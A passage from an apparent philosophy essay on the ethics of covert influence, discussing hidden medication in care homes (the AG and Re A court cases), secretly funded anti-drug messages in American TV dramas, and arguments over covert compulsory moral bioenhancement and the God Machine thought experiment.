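In AG's case, nobody had taken enough care over the decision. CASCAIDr's *AG (by her litigation friend the Official Solicitor) v BMBC & SNH* (2017) describes a 92-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. In October 2014 she was living in squalor with no food in the house. She fell, went to hospital and refused respite care. Professionals judged that she lacked the capacity to decide about her care and placed her in a home.

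The home needed a formal authorisation to keep her there, and a legal challenge to it revealed the hidden medicine. Staff had begun covertly giving AG promethazine, a sedating antihistamine, in November 2014, and changed to diazepam, which her GP had prescribed, in February 2015. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Covert medication and deprivation of liberty*, District Judge Bellamy concluded in 2016 that nobody seemed to have considered the first covert use properly or arranged to review it. The judge also concluded that the home had apparently not told the council, which supervised the authorisation, about the diazepam, and that no relative, representative or social worker appeared to have had any part in the decision.

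The sedatives did not appear to have harmed AG. If only harm mattered, she would have had nothing to complain of. Bellamy nevertheless called covert medication "a serious interference with a person's autonomy" and asked for much stricter safeguards. Homes should consult family and health professionals fully, make sure the authorisation mentions the treatment, and review it regularly, perhaps every month if the authorisation is a long one. Any change of drug should trigger another review. Bellamy also endorsed the council's own guidance that cases should go to court immediately if the people consulted disagree. (The ruling does not bind other courts.)

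Someone who holds the risk view can explain nearly all of this. Reviews catch mistakes, and relatives may notice when a home sedates people for its own convenience. *Chemical restraint as behavioural euthanasia* examines seven cases from an Australian public inquiry into aged care. In four of them, homes gave residents drugs to change their behaviour without the family's knowledge and consent.

But Bellamy also applied a rule from the Mental Capacity Act that the risk view explains less easily. Before acting, carers must ask whether they could achieve their purpose as effectively while restricting the person's rights and freedom less. If AG would take her tablet openly after a cup of tea and a chat, they should not hide it, even if hiding it would be just as safe. People treat acts they regard as pro tanto wrong in the same way. The interrogator, for example, ought to prefer an honest question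 when it would work equally well. Defenders of the risk view could call the rule a useful precaution, since open methods are usually safer, but Bellamy didn't explain it that way. The judgment treats AG as having a right to respect for her private life, which she kept when she lost the capacity to make decisions about her care.

### Whether people who can't decide can still complain

One could argue that this right is a legal formality. If covert medication wrongs people by overriding their decisions, it can't wrong someone who cannot make them. Parry's proposed right to control how others use one's good belongs only to competent people, so it would not protect AG either. And few people object when parents stir antibiotics into a toddler's yoghurt.

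The comparison with toddlers leaves out AG's history. She had run her own life for decades and presumably had settled views about doctors, sedatives and being fussed over. Carers can still respect or ignore those views when she can no longer apply them herself.

The argument is weaker still for people who lack capacity but come closer to having it. The Court of Appeal's *Re A (Covert Medication: Residence)* (2024) concerns A, a woman with a mild learning disability, autism and epilepsy. Her ovaries did not work properly, and she would not go through puberty without hormone tablets, which she refused. A judge found that A's mother had either failed to encourage her to take them or discouraged her. In 2019, when A was 20, the court moved her to a care home and restricted contact with her mother, later stopping it for a time. A still refused the tablets. From December 2020, with the court's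 permission, staff offered them to her every day and crushed them into her food when she said no.

Everyone who assessed A agreed that she lacked the capacity to decide about this treatment, but she had a view about it and held to it for years. In January 2024 she told her solicitor that her mother would not force her to take the medicine, "because it's my body". By then she had been taking it unknowingly for three years. Martin (2024), a clinical psychologist who observed several of the hearings, points out that the staff also deceived A by offering her the medicine every day, because this led her to think they were respecting her refusals.

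It would be strange if A had no complaint about being secretly medicated and a slightly more able woman had a complete one. The law has to treat capacity as all or nothing, because staff need to know whether a refusal is binding. But the abilities behind capacity vary by degrees, and plausibly the wrong does too. A could understand that other people were making a fool of her. Someone with very advanced dementia may no longer know what a tablet is, so she has hardly any decision for carers to bypass. She is still entitled to have them act for her good, as she used to understand it, and not sedate her for their own convenience.

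### Secrecy or force

According to *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry*, defenders of covert medication often argue that it is far less intrusive than the alternative of restraining and injecting someone. University Hospital Southampton's *Covert treatment* describes a doctor who secretly treated a patient's bouts of apparent mania, which turned out to be epilepsy, and the attacks stopped. Regulators accepted that this was lawful, but the hospital wanted the doctor to promise formally never to do it again. The note drily raises the question of whether the board would have preferred a compulsory injection.

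The board could have had a reason. Patients who are held down know what is happening to them, so they can protest or ask for a lawyer. The staff also have to face them, which discourages using force lightly. AG's sedation was discovered only because somebody had challenged a different decision. But openness helps only if patients can use what they know. If a man with severe dementia forgets every injection and is terrified again by the next one, openness does him little good, and hiding the drug in his pudding seems kinder.

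*Covert Treatment in Psychiatry: Do No Harm, True, But Also Dare to Care* also defends the practice. It compares a psychotic patient's aggression to a typhoid patient's fever, since both are symptoms that subside with treatment. As the patient calms down, exhausted relatives recover their morale and become more willing to help. The comparison fits the patient's behaviour but not always his refusal, since people also refuse antipsychotics because of the side effects. Relief for the family, however deserved, does not show that the drug is for his good.

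### Would she have agreed?

Defenders look for some form of consent because it would answer much of the objection, and the most convincing form is consent given in advance. Suppose a woman with recurring psychosis writes, while she is well, "If I become ill again and refuse my tablets, my husband may hide them in my food." He would then be carrying out her decision, much as Amy's friends would have been if she had asked them to do whatever it took. English law doesn't oblige anyone to follow such a request, but carers must take it into account. If she had instead validly refused the drug in advance, her later loss of capacity would not generally allow others to give it to her.

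Even so, someone has to judge when she is ill enough for her note to apply, and she may insist at the time that she has simply changed her mind. She may also remember what she wrote, suspect that her husband is medicating her food, and stop eating what he cooks.

Most patients have left no written wishes, and carers then tend to say that the patient would have agreed. This could mean agreeing to the drug or agreeing to have it hidden in her food. A woman who took thyroid tablets without fuss for thirty years would very likely want to keep taking them, but she might still hate anyone tampering with her meals. For A, even the question about the drug had no clear answer. She had never been assessed as able to make the decision, so there was no earlier competent view to consult, and her own legal representatives conceded that some patients with capacity choose not to take this medicine.

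Where the evidence is good, carers can use imagined consent to judge what fits the patient's values, which is why AG's relatives should have been asked. But imagined consent is not permission. A neighbour who would have lent her car if asked has still not lent it, and a borrower who had time to ask and didn't owes her an explanation. When a patient can't be asked, carers have to guess, and they should admit that they are guessing.

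Approval given afterwards looks better at first, because a real person gives it. A man takes hidden antipsychotics, his delusions fade, his family tell him what they did, and he thanks them. The trouble is that the drug helped to produce the gratitude. If it had merely made him placid and easily pleased, he might have thanked them just as warmly. His thanks can't show that the treatment restored his judgment, because we have to know that already before we can rely on them. (The problem would be much worse if a hidden influence had shaped the outlook of a whole society.)

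The patient's later approval still counts for something, and it counts for more if it matches what he said before he fell ill or lasts after he stops the drug. Continued anger isn't decisive either, since he may be angry because he is still ill. But if we need other evidence to decide which reaction to trust, our conclusion depends mostly on that evidence.

People also tend to mistake later cooperation for approval. Srinivasan and Thara (2002), in *Management of Medication Noncompliance in Schizophrenia by Families in India*, studied patients at an urban clinic whose families had hidden medicine under a psychiatrist's supervision. As their symptoms eased, the patients began taking treatment voluntarily. But only a minority knew they had been medicated secretly, and many of those reacted badly. The others didn't know about the deception, so their cooperation could not show that they approved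 of it.

### Telling A

A's doctors expected her to react badly too. By 2022 she had gone through puberty, which was the main purpose of the treatment, and needed a maintenance dose to protect her bones and heart. At a session in early 2023, staff told her that she had gone through puberty but did not tell her what had caused it. The professionals caring for her all agreed that she should not learn about the hidden tablets. One doctor said that telling her would be like deliberately stepping on a landmine when one could try to find a way through the minefield.

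Mr Justice Poole, who had taken over the case, thought no option was safe, because it would take only "one person to make one mistake on one day" for A to find out. He feared that finding out by accident could destroy whatever trust she still had in health workers, but he expected less damage if people she knew told her in a planned way. Telling her also seemed to offer the best chance that she would agree to take the medicine. In March 2024 he decided that the covert doses should stop, that A should be told about them and that she should go home to her mother. The Court of Appeal upheld his decision in May.

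She went home on 5 July. Martin (2024), reporting on the final hearing that October, writes that A was taking the hormones by choice, as her mother and the judge both confirmed. She had met social workers and was dealing with her GP, but she would not see the hospital consultant or accept outside carers. The judge also mentioned being told, apparently by A herself, that the medicine should not have been given to her secretly.

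If that was A, she accepted the treatment but objected to how she had received it. Her opinion is better evidence than the grateful patient's, because hormone tablets are less likely than antipsychotics to have produced it. Her objection is also what we would expect if covert medication can wrong people it benefits.

Her case is much weaker evidence about what discovery does to trust. A had told her solicitor months earlier, "I will never believe or trust any of you," so she had little trust left to lose. She also got what she most wanted, her home, within days of hearing the news, and her mother was now encouraging her to take the tablets. Another patient who finds powder at the bottom of a cup, with nobody there to explain, could react very differently. *Moving forward in Re A* (Niven Withers, 2024), a social worker's account of the same hearing, warns that mistrust of professionals may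 persist unless they build a careful, lasting relationship with A and her mother.

Hiding medicine can do harm even before the patient finds out. Dean, Guidry-Grimes and Victor (2020) describe a "deception loop" in *What's in the applesauce?*. A patient improves on hidden medicine but can't know why, so she sees no reason to start taking it openly, while her carers become surer that it works. They can tell her and risk losing her trust and cooperation, or say nothing and leave her ignorant of something important about her own health. Saying nothing is easier, and plans for covert medication often include no date or method for stopping. A's plan had neither, and Poole concluded that nobody should start covert medication without asking how it will end.

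Dean and colleagues accept that covert medication may be permissible when there is no suitable alternative, but they think it does more moral harm the longer it continues and that carers should keep reconsidering it. They also think it matters that the medicine is hidden in food. What to eat is one of the few choices people in institutions have left, and eating familiar things with people they trust helps them hold on to a sense of who they are. A patient who starts to suspect the food she has to eat can lose that help too.

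## Anti-drug messages placed in American television dramas

From 1998, the White House Office of National Drug Control Policy (the drug office) gave American television networks financial credit for episodes of dramas and comedies with anti-drug storylines. Nobody asked the millions of viewers whether they wanted these messages, and the networks did not tell them about the arrangement. It became widely known in January 2000, when the freelance writer Daniel Forbes described it in *Prime-time propaganda* (2000), an article for the online magazine Salon.

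### How the credits worked

Congress had backed a plan to spend about $1 billion over five years on advertising to keep young people off drugs. The media had to match the money with public service, so a network that sold the drug office $1 million of advertising had to provide another $1 million worth of public service. According to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2000), which regulates American broadcasting, networks had to meet at least 51% of this requirement by showing public service announcements free. They could meet the rest in other ways, including programmes that showed the consequences of drug or alcohol abuse.

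An episode that earned credit therefore left the network with more airtime to sell. The lawyer Robert Corn-Revere repeated the formula Salon had reported when he testified at the hearing published as the House Commerce Committee's *The White House, the Networks and TV Censorship* (2000). A half-hour programme earned credit worth three 30-second advertisements, and an hour-long programme earned five. If a 30-second slot in a sitcom sold for $100,000, an approved episode would earn $300,000 in credit.

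Alan Levitt, who ran the campaign, gave the totals in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Oversight Hearing on Office of National Drug Control Policy Anti-Drug Media Campaign* (2000). Thirty-nine programmes had earned $21,820,329 in credit for 130 original episodes and 353 repeats. That credit was about a tenth of what the media had contributed to the match.

It is unclear whether the credits changed any scripts. CBS submitted two scripts before broadcast to find out whether they qualified. Its senior vice president, Martin Franks, said that when the answer to a submission was no, the network moved on. ABC said it would have made all its credited episodes anyway. It refused to take part in the programme credits for a second year when it understood that it would have to submit scripts in advance. But Senator Ben Nighthorse Campbell said that a CBS producer had reported pressure from network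 officials to change a script. Salon reported that almost none of the writers and producers knew about the credits.

Representative Edward Markey pointed out that if the credits had not influenced the programmes, as the networks claimed, the government had given up free advertising in return for stories the networks would have shown anyway. And if the writers of *Cosby* would have written the same scene without the credit, viewers could not complain that the government had influenced them through it, only that it had rewarded the network without their knowledge.

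### The officials' defence and the critics' complaint

Levitt told the senators, "We have not done this in secret." Congress had authorised the drug office to work with the entertainment industry on anti-drug messages, and several newspapers had mentioned the credits in 1998. *USA Today* had reported that scripts approved by the White House could count. Levitt added that taking part was voluntary and that his office had never asked anyone to change a script. He also thought storylines worked better than advertisements, because people leave the room during commercials but stay to see what happens to a favourite character.

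Much of the criticism concerned broadcasters' freedom. The American Civil Liberties Union said the government had acted unconstitutionally by trying to alter programmes. Viewers had a different complaint, which Representative Heather Wilson expressed at the House hearing. She did not object to the government promoting a message, but asked whether people had a right to know "when they are being propagandized by their government".

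The drug office's deputy director, Donald Vereen, a physician, replied that the campaign was not propaganda because every message rested on scientific facts. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that manipulation requires falsehoods. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes a test by Keith Dowding, on which honest persuaders offer the reasons that convince them too and are willing to change their own minds. The officials presumably believed that drugs were dangerous, so they met the first condition. They were not willing to change their minds, but few advertisers would be either.

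However, a true message can still mislead people about who is behind it. A viewer who hears a warning from the drug office can allow for the office's interest in giving it. If she hears the same warning in a drama, she may take it as a sign that writers with no connection to the government have reached the same conclusion. If the networks were telling the truth, the writers often had reached it independently, but viewers had no way to find out which stories had earned money.

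### The regulator's ruling

NORML, which campaigns to reform marijuana laws, complained to the FCC about five networks. American law requires stations to announce who has paid for what they broadcast, because audiences are "entitled to know by whom they are being persuaded". In December 2000 the FCC agreed with NORML that the credits were a form of payment, even though the networks had shown similar stories without payment before the campaign began.

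Stations have to announce a payment only if someone has made or promised it by the time of the broadcast. The drug office never gave credit before an episode was first shown, and it turned down a significant number of submissions. The FCC therefore found no violation in the first broadcasts. It added that announcing a sponsor every time would have misled viewers about the episodes that earned no credit. Networks did have to name the drug office when they repeated an episode that had already received credit and knew that more would follow, though the FCC imposed no penalty for past failures. NORML (2000) announced that the FCC had ruled in its favour, which is an overstatement because the decision mostly cleared the networks.

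By then the drug office had changed its procedure. *White House issues new guidelines for reviewing TV scripts* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2000) describes the new rule, under which programmes could earn credit only through a review after broadcast. This gave writers some protection from official interference but did little for viewers because, on the FCC's reasoning, a network has nothing to announce while it is waiting to hear whether it will receive credit.

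### What the national evaluation found

Levitt said in 2000 that the campaign was working, and in his written testimony he cited a 13% fall in adolescent drug use between 1997 and 1998. That was weak evidence because the campaign had run in only twelve cities until July 1998.

Robert Hornik and colleagues published a much better test in 2008. Interviewers visited nationally representative samples of young people, aged 9 to 18, up to four times between late 1999 and June 2004. The first round included 8,117 people and the last 5,126. Interviewers asked how many anti-drug advertisements each person remembered, and about marijuana use, intentions and attitudes. Nearly everyone had seen some of the advertisements, so the researchers compared people who had seen more with people who had seen fewer, adjusting for other differences between them. They also checked whether exposure in one round predicted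 attitudes and behaviour in the next.

Most analyses showed no effect. In some rounds, young people who had seen more of the advertisements later had weaker intentions to avoid marijuana, or were more likely to start using it. Hornik and colleagues concluded that the campaign was unlikely to have helped and might have done some harm. One possible reason is that constant warnings give young people the impression that everybody else is taking drugs.

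The study measured exposure to advertisements, so it cannot show what effect the hidden storylines had. They may have worked better than the advertisements, as Levitt expected, or they may have failed in the same way. The result still weakens his defence, because anyone who defends hidden influence by its benefits needs evidence of those benefits. It doesn't settle whether viewers would have had grounds for complaint if the storylines had kept thousands of teenagers off drugs.

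### The publicity principle

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposed a test for what governments may do without telling people. Under this test, an action that affects other people's rights is unjust if the agent could not announce the principle behind it without defeating his own purpose. For example, nobody would sign a treaty with a ruler who announced that he would break treaties whenever it suited him. Kant meant the test only to detect injustice. An action that passes may still be unjust, because a ruler too powerful to resist can announce his plans and still carry them out.

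John Rawls made publicity a condition on principles of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People choosing the basic principles of their society must choose ones they would be content for everybody to know. This rules out principles that work only while most citizens misunderstand them. Rawls was writing about the main institutions of a society, not television scripts.

Thaler and Sunstein took the idea from Rawls and applied it to particular policies in *Nudge* (2008). Their publicity principle forbids a government to adopt any policy that it could not or would not defend publicly to its citizens. They argue, as a practical matter, that officials who keep an embarrassing secret may be found out. They also argue that a government fails to respect people if it treats them in ways it could not openly defend to them. Like the hypothetical disclosure test for pension defaults, the principle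 concerns what officials could say, so a government might satisfy it without telling anyone anything.

The credits pass this test fairly easily. Levitt defended them to senators, and they had continued after the newspaper reports of 1998. Script review before broadcast does less well, since the drug office dropped it within days of the Salon article.

Kant's version raises more doubt about the individual messages. In 2002 the Ad Council, a non-profit organisation that helped to run the campaign, asked the FCC to exempt the drug office from identifying itself as a sponsor. According to NORML's *FCC Rules White House Drug Office Must Be Identified As Sponsor* (2002), the Ad Council argued that naming the office would damage the credibility of its public service announcements. The FCC refused. If the Ad Council was right, the announcements worked partly because people did not know who sponsored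 them, and this would presumably be even more true of a scene in a drama.

Viewers who cannot check the science themselves have to rely partly on what they know about the source of a message. A defender could say that teenagers who distrust the government may reject a good warning because of where it comes from, so hiding the source helps them judge it on its merits. The argument has some force, but a drug company could use it to defend paying for a storyline in which a doctor praises its new tablet.

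### Announcing the policy and announcing each message

The officials and their critics were partly arguing about different kinds of openness. Levitt could show that his office had announced the policy in general, while Wilson wanted people to know when a particular message came from the government. The philosopher Luc Bovens drew this distinction in a 2009 essay on nudging, using the example of a government that tells citizens it will use subliminal images but not when. He thought it should at least be possible for a watchful person to spot each use.

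Even the general announcement had not reached many people. Campbell, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the campaign, learned about the credits from the front page of a newspaper. If he had missed the reports of 1998, a fourteen-year-old watching *Cosby* was unlikely to have seen them. Congress had passed the law "in broad daylight", as Representative John Dingell said, but citizens can hardly object to a policy they have not heard of.

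If everyone had known about the policy, voters could have opposed it and viewers could have been more sceptical of anti-drug stories. But viewers would have had to be equally sceptical of every such story, including those by writers who had never heard of the credits. They could have judged the message in a particular episode only if that episode had carried a notice.

People don't always owe one another notice of each act. A shop may tell its staff that it sends in disguised customers without identifying them, since the staff know the arrangement and a warning would make the check useless. The drug office had less excuse for silence, because its purpose was to change what viewers thought and telling them would have been easy. Jef Loeb, an advertising executive, suggested at the House hearing that programmes should mention the government's role in their titles and credits. The WB network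 had already acknowledged "technical guidance" from the drug office in two episodes, but the FCC pointed out that this did not reveal the payment.

A line in the closing credits would not interrupt the story, and it would let viewers reconsider what they had seen. The drug office and the networks therefore seem to have owed the public both a general announcement of the policy and a notice with each episode. Citizens needed the announcement to decide whether they wanted such a policy at all, while the notice was owed to the people each message was meant to persuade. The FCC was concerned about episodes that might never earn credit, but the notice could simply say that the network may seek payment for the programme.

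### Whether governments owe more than screenwriters and friends

Suppose a screenwriter whose brother died of an overdose writes the same scene, hoping to put viewers off drugs. Hardly anyone would say she owes viewers a notice, because they know that writers put their opinions into stories. If someone pays her to include the scene, viewers are owed an announcement because of the payment, whether it comes from a brewery or the drug office.

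Governments have further reasons to be open. In a column that the House committee reprinted, Charles Krauthammer pointed out that a government, unlike Coca-Cola, can tax, audit and imprison people. This is a good reason to keep officials away from scripts, since a network may find it hard to refuse them. But this argument concerns the risk of abuse, so it applies less to a harmless message that a network is happy to show.

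Another reason applies even to harmless messages. Officials act on behalf of citizens and with their money, so citizens are entitled to judge what they do. Noggle similarly says that manipulation appears to undermine the consent on which democratic governments depend. In 1996 the head of the drug office spoke out against a Californian ballot measure on the medical use of marijuana, which voters passed. Corn-Revere asked whether the office could legitimately have tried to change their minds through prime-time dramas. If it had, voters would have been deciding on drug policy under the hidden influence of the officials whose policy it was. They could complain of this even if the officials were right about marijuana.

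Markey's comparison with childhood vaccination suggests a defense of the campaign, since its main targets were children aged 11 to 13 and their parents were likely to approve. But parents know when a doctor vaccinates their child. The campaign also targeted parents, who were competent adults.

A friend can owe more openness than a government in other respects. Amy trusted her friends and told them things she would never have told an official, so their lie was a betrayal in a way that a storyline shown to strangers could not be. But her friends did not have to publish a policy on when they would deceive people, because she had not given them authority over anyone. A viewer of *Cosby* lost much less than Amy did, and her complaint as a viewer is slight if the message was true and the writers would have included it anyway. She has a stronger complaint as a citizen, because the drug office was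 spending public money to influence her and left her to find out from the press.

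## Proposals to improve everyone's morality in secret

The White House drug office hoped to change teenagers' views on drugs through television stories. Moral bioenhancement would instead use drugs or other biological means to make people behave better. Nobody has a reliable method yet. Most proposals aim to increase sympathy or self-control, for example with oxytocin, a hormone that may make people more trusting and cooperative.

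In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu gave a reason to look for a way to make people more moral. Science is putting the means of mass killing within reach of individuals, who might, for example, engineer a strain of smallpox that wipes out most of humanity. Among billions of people, a few will be wicked enough to want this, and drugs that make people cleverer would help them do it. Persson and Savulescu call the danger "ultimate harm", meaning the end of humanity or a condition so bad that life is no longer worth living.

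They concluded that safe moral enhancements, if developed, should be obligatory, because the people who most need them are least likely to volunteer. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes their comparison with "education or fluoride in the water". According to *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, they have since moved away from compulsion.

Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, explain that an enhanced person would feel more sympathy in response to reasons for it, such as somebody's suffering. It is unclear whether any drug could do this. Robert Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, points out that alcohol and ecstasy can make people loving or brave, but do so whether or not the object deserves love or the cause deserves courage. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* warns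 that greater empathy may make people kinder to their own group and harsher towards outsiders, which would be a bad side effect in a programme meant to prevent war and terrorism.

### Crutchfield's argument for secrecy

The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield thinks that if moral bioenhancement ought to be compulsory, it ought also to be secret. In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, Crutchfield (2019) imagines doctors giving it to children along with their vaccinations. Nobody would tell the parents or enter it in the children's medical records, and only a few people would know that the programme existed. The water supply and the ventilation of public buildings are other possible routes.

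His argument has five steps:

1. Moral bioenhancement is necessary to prevent ultimate harm, and it is safe and effective, so it should be compulsory.
2. A compulsory programme would be a public health measure, because it would protect a whole population.
3. It should therefore meet the standards of public health ethics, which differ from the standards for treating an individual patient.
4. By those standards, a secret programme does better than an open one on utility (the overall balance of benefit), liberty, equality and fairness, and at least as well on autonomy. An open programme does better on transparency, solidarity and perhaps trust.
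5. Utility, liberty, equality and fairness matter more than transparency, solidarity and trust, so a compulsory programme should be secret.

Crutchfield assumes that moral enhancement should be compulsory and doesn't try to prove it. His conclusion is therefore conditional, and he says himself that the argument "cuts both ways". Someone who accepts his argument about secrecy but finds a secret programme unacceptable can reject compulsion instead, which leaves voluntary enhancement or none.

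### Whether the drug could be safe and effective enough

It is reasonable to assume a safe and effective drug for the sake of argument, but secrecy would make that assumption harder to satisfy. Doctors discover rare side effects partly by looking at what their patients have taken, so they cannot connect an unusual illness with the drug if nobody records the treatment. Crutchfield accepts that an open programme would be preferable if it were considerably safer, and it might be, because doctors could detect side effects more easily.

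The drug would also have to work on nearly everyone. A vaccination campaign can succeed while missing some people, because an infection dies out when too few people can catch it. But if one person can cause ultimate harm, a drug that improves 99% of people still leaves millions who might cause it. Crutchfield replies that people who never use public water, vaccines or public buildings are unlikely to have access to dangerous technology. This addresses people who never receive the drug, but not those who receive it and don't improve.

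### The comparison with fluoride

Crutchfield supports the second step by citing public health measures that limit individual freedom. Quarantine can confine people who turn out not to be infected. People who brush carefully and avoid sugar don't need fluoride, but they get it in their water. He infers that a moral enhancement programme could include people who are already good.

These examples support giving everyone the same treatment but not secrecy, because health authorities fluoridate water openly. Residents can argue about it, vote against the politicians who approved it or buy bottled water. Crutchfield admits that he can't easily name a covert public health measure: "If I know about them, then they weren't very covert". Unlike fluoride, a drug that changed people's values could also change whether they would object to it.

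In *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy* (2019), Alexander Zambrano questions whether the programme is a public health matter. According to Austin-Eames's *Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?* (2023), Zambrano bases his objection on the Siracusa Principles, which set conditions for governments that want to restrict people's rights. In his reply, *It's better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement*, Crutchfield rejects the objection because he considers these conditions too strong. More recently, *Why Public Health Is Not About Public Goods* uses oxytocin-like compounds in the water supply as an example of something that benefits the public by medical means but that we have good reasons not to call public health.

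It seems right to doubt that improving people's morality in secret is a public health measure. Aiming to protect large populations from harm is not enough, or nuclear disarmament would be a public health measure too. Crutchfield must rely on the treatment being medical, and giving someone a drug to change her character is not obviously a way of looking after her health. But his argument doesn't need the public health label. Austin-Eames grants him the label because anyone comparing a secret programme with an open one would need to consider liberty, utility and equality anyway.

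The label may even count against Crutchfield. One of the public health frameworks he uses lists transparency among its principles, and another requires officials to justify publicly any measure that infringes important values, much as the publicity principle does. Crutchfield reduces these requirements to considerations that can be outweighed. In a 2021 book, *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good*, he argues directly that a public health measure can be permissible without transparency. According to Austin-Eames, Crutchfield cites evidence that openness about government decisions can reduce trust, and that many people are content to stay out of policymaking as long as they could look into it if they wished. Austin-Eames replies that people can't look into a programme they have never heard of. If the evidence is sound, it supports giving government decisions little publicity, but it doesn't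 support concealing them.

### How much secrecy would add

Crutchfield gives two reasons for thinking that a secret programme would do more good than an open one. Some people would refuse or evade an open programme, leaving more people who might cause ultimate harm. Others would take the drug unwillingly and suffer from knowing they had taken it.

Austin-Eames accepts that secrecy would probably reach more people but asks how much safer this would make everyone. He imagines a government disguising Covid-19 vaccines as flu vaccines. Only about 3% of people in Britain refused the Covid vaccine in the summer of 2021, so the deception would have gained little and risked a great deal of trust. The comparison is not quite fair to Crutchfield, because one person who refuses a Covid vaccine can't destroy humanity, but the question is still a good one. Preventing ultimate harm may be important enough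 to justify compulsion, but an open programme would also do much to prevent it, so only the extra protection from secrecy can count in its favour.

Crutchfield has argued elsewhere that the extra protection would be very large, because people who know that a drug produced their new moral attitudes will stop trusting those attitudes, and the enhancement will fail. This seems doubtful as a general claim, since people who know that wine has made them friendly usually stay friendly until it wears off. They might think differently about a permanent change, but that would need to be tested.

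As for the distress of knowing, Austin-Eames points out that many people might be glad to learn that they were becoming better parents and friends. Nobody has established which reaction would be more common. Crutchfield also concedes that discovery might destabilise society and its government, though he replies that ultimate harm would destabilise them too.

### Liberty and equality

An open programme would need penalties for people who refuse, such as fines, exclusion from parts of society or, in severe cases, prison. A secret programme would need none, so Crutchfield thinks it restricts liberty less. He adds in his book that an intrusion is greater when people know about it. Austin-Eames answers that people who don't know about the intrusion only think they have more liberty.

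Austin-Eames seems right. A woman who objects strongly enough to an open programme can pay the fine and keep her character as it is, whereas a secret programme spares her the fine because she cannot refuse. Similarly, staff who hide a tablet in a patient's soup avoid holding her down, but they don't leave her free to refuse the tablet.

Crutchfield's point about equality is better. In an open programme, rich people could afford fines that poor people couldn't, and doctors who disapproved might quietly let some patients avoid it. Secrecy would prevent both. He blames the inequality between the people who run the programme and everyone else on compulsion, but some of it comes from secrecy. The organisers may have more power than the people they treat even in an open programme, but secrecy also means that a handful of people know an important fact about everybody's mind and nobody else can question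 them about it.

Sparrow's general objection to moral enhancement makes this inequality more worrying. If people are too immoral to be trusted with modern technology, it is hard to see why anyone should trust them with technology for altering one another's motives. A government could use it to make people docile, which is probably easier than making them good. Crutchfield suggests that the organisers might take the enhancement themselves, which could strengthen their moral motivation to keep the secret. But the enhancement could equally make them want to confess.

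### Whether secrecy protects autonomy

Crutchfield divides autonomy into independence from outside influence and the authenticity of one's desires and values. He argues that compulsion, not secrecy, threatens independence, so making a compulsory programme open would not protect it better. He also doubts that an open or a covert programme would threaten independence much, since small influences affect moral behaviour all the time. In one experiment, people who had found a dime in a phone booth were much more likely to post a letter that someone seemed to have lost.

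But accidental influences don't excuse deliberate ones, as the case of the subway passenger showed. This programme would also change people's character for life, whereas finding a dime affects their behaviour for an afternoon.

Zambrano argues that people in an open programme could at least reject the values the drug gave them. Crutchfield replies that a drug whose effects people could reject at will would be useless. Austin-Eames doubts that they could, because people cannot simply stop valuing their families when they learn how they came to value them. He thinks an open programme protects independence because people can refuse the drug and accept the penalty. He might have added that they could campaign to end the programme, which would matter even to people who had already taken the drug.

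More surprisingly, Crutchfield claims that secrecy preserves authenticity better than disclosure does. A woman who knows that a drug made her generous may find it hard to regard her generosity as her own. If she doesn't know, she can accept it wholeheartedly.

Zambrano objects that an evil genius could use the same method to give people immoral desires, which they would accept as their own even though the desires would plainly not be authentic. According to Austin-Eames, Crutchfield accepts in reply that these desires would be authentic. Austin-Eames thinks this is extremely implausible, and adds that successful brainwashing would then produce authentic beliefs too. People who disagree about what authenticity requires can still agree with him, because if deceiving people about where their values came from could make those values authentic, the most thorough manipulators would do the least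 damage to autonomy.

Crutchfield's case for secrecy therefore depends mostly on how many people would evade an open programme and how dangerous they would be. He offers no way of ranking the values on each side. He says only that liberty, utility, equality and fairness have been more central to moral and political philosophy than transparency, trust and solidarity, and that anyone who ranks those last three higher must show why. But someone can agree that utility usually matters more than transparency and still refuse to give up nearly all transparency for a small or unknown gain in utility.

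### The God Machine

In a 2012 thought experiment, Savulescu and Persson imagined the God Machine, a powerful computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and can change them within nanoseconds without their noticing. The machine leaves people's characters as they are. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it makes him change his mind or forget the idea. The would-be murderer believes that he thought better of it himself. The machine ignores lesser wrongs such as petty theft.

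People in the story know that the machine exists but not how often it intervenes, like the citizens in Bovens's example of subliminal images. Crutchfield's programme, by contrast, is itself secret.

Savulescu and Persson don't count this as moral enhancement, because it doesn't improve anybody's motives. They repeat the point in *Enharrisment* (2016), where they accept that the machine undermines freedom. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* observes that someone who cannot act on his immoral motives may still have them.

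Savulescu and Persson think people would lose very little freedom, partly because the machine leaves nearly every choice alone. They compare it to laws against murder, which nobody thinks make the citizens of a decent state slaves. They accept that the machine goes further than the law, since people can break laws, but they think the crimes it prevents are horrible enough to justify this.

They also argue, drawing on Harry Frankfurt, that people who never trigger the machine act just as freely as before. Suppose that a mechanism in a woman's brain would force her to do the right thing if she were about to choose the wrong one. She chooses the right thing for her own reasons, so the mechanism does nothing. She seems to deserve as much praise as anybody else, although she could not have chosen otherwise. Similarly, a man who decides to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked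 stays there freely.

The philosopher John Harris disagrees in *Moral Blindness* (2016), citing John Locke, who used the locked room to show that a man may stay voluntarily and still not be at liberty to leave. The two sides are partly talking about different things. The man's decision to stay is his own, as Persson and Savulescu say, but he also lacks an option he believes he has, and whether this matters depends on the option.

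### The freedom to do wrong

The machine takes away what Harris calls the "freedom to fall", after Milton's *Paradise Lost*. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) argues that the reliable ways to improve people morally are upbringing, education and methods that help them think better in general. For him, being good means choosing, for reasons, not to do wrong, rather than merely happening to do no wrong.

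He has also objected that the machine would prevent people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from theft and tax evasion. They cite Ivan Karamazov, who asks in Dostoevsky's novel why anyone should need to know good and evil if that knowledge requires a child to be tortured. This is a strong reply, because no one should have to be murdered so that the murderer can learn from it.

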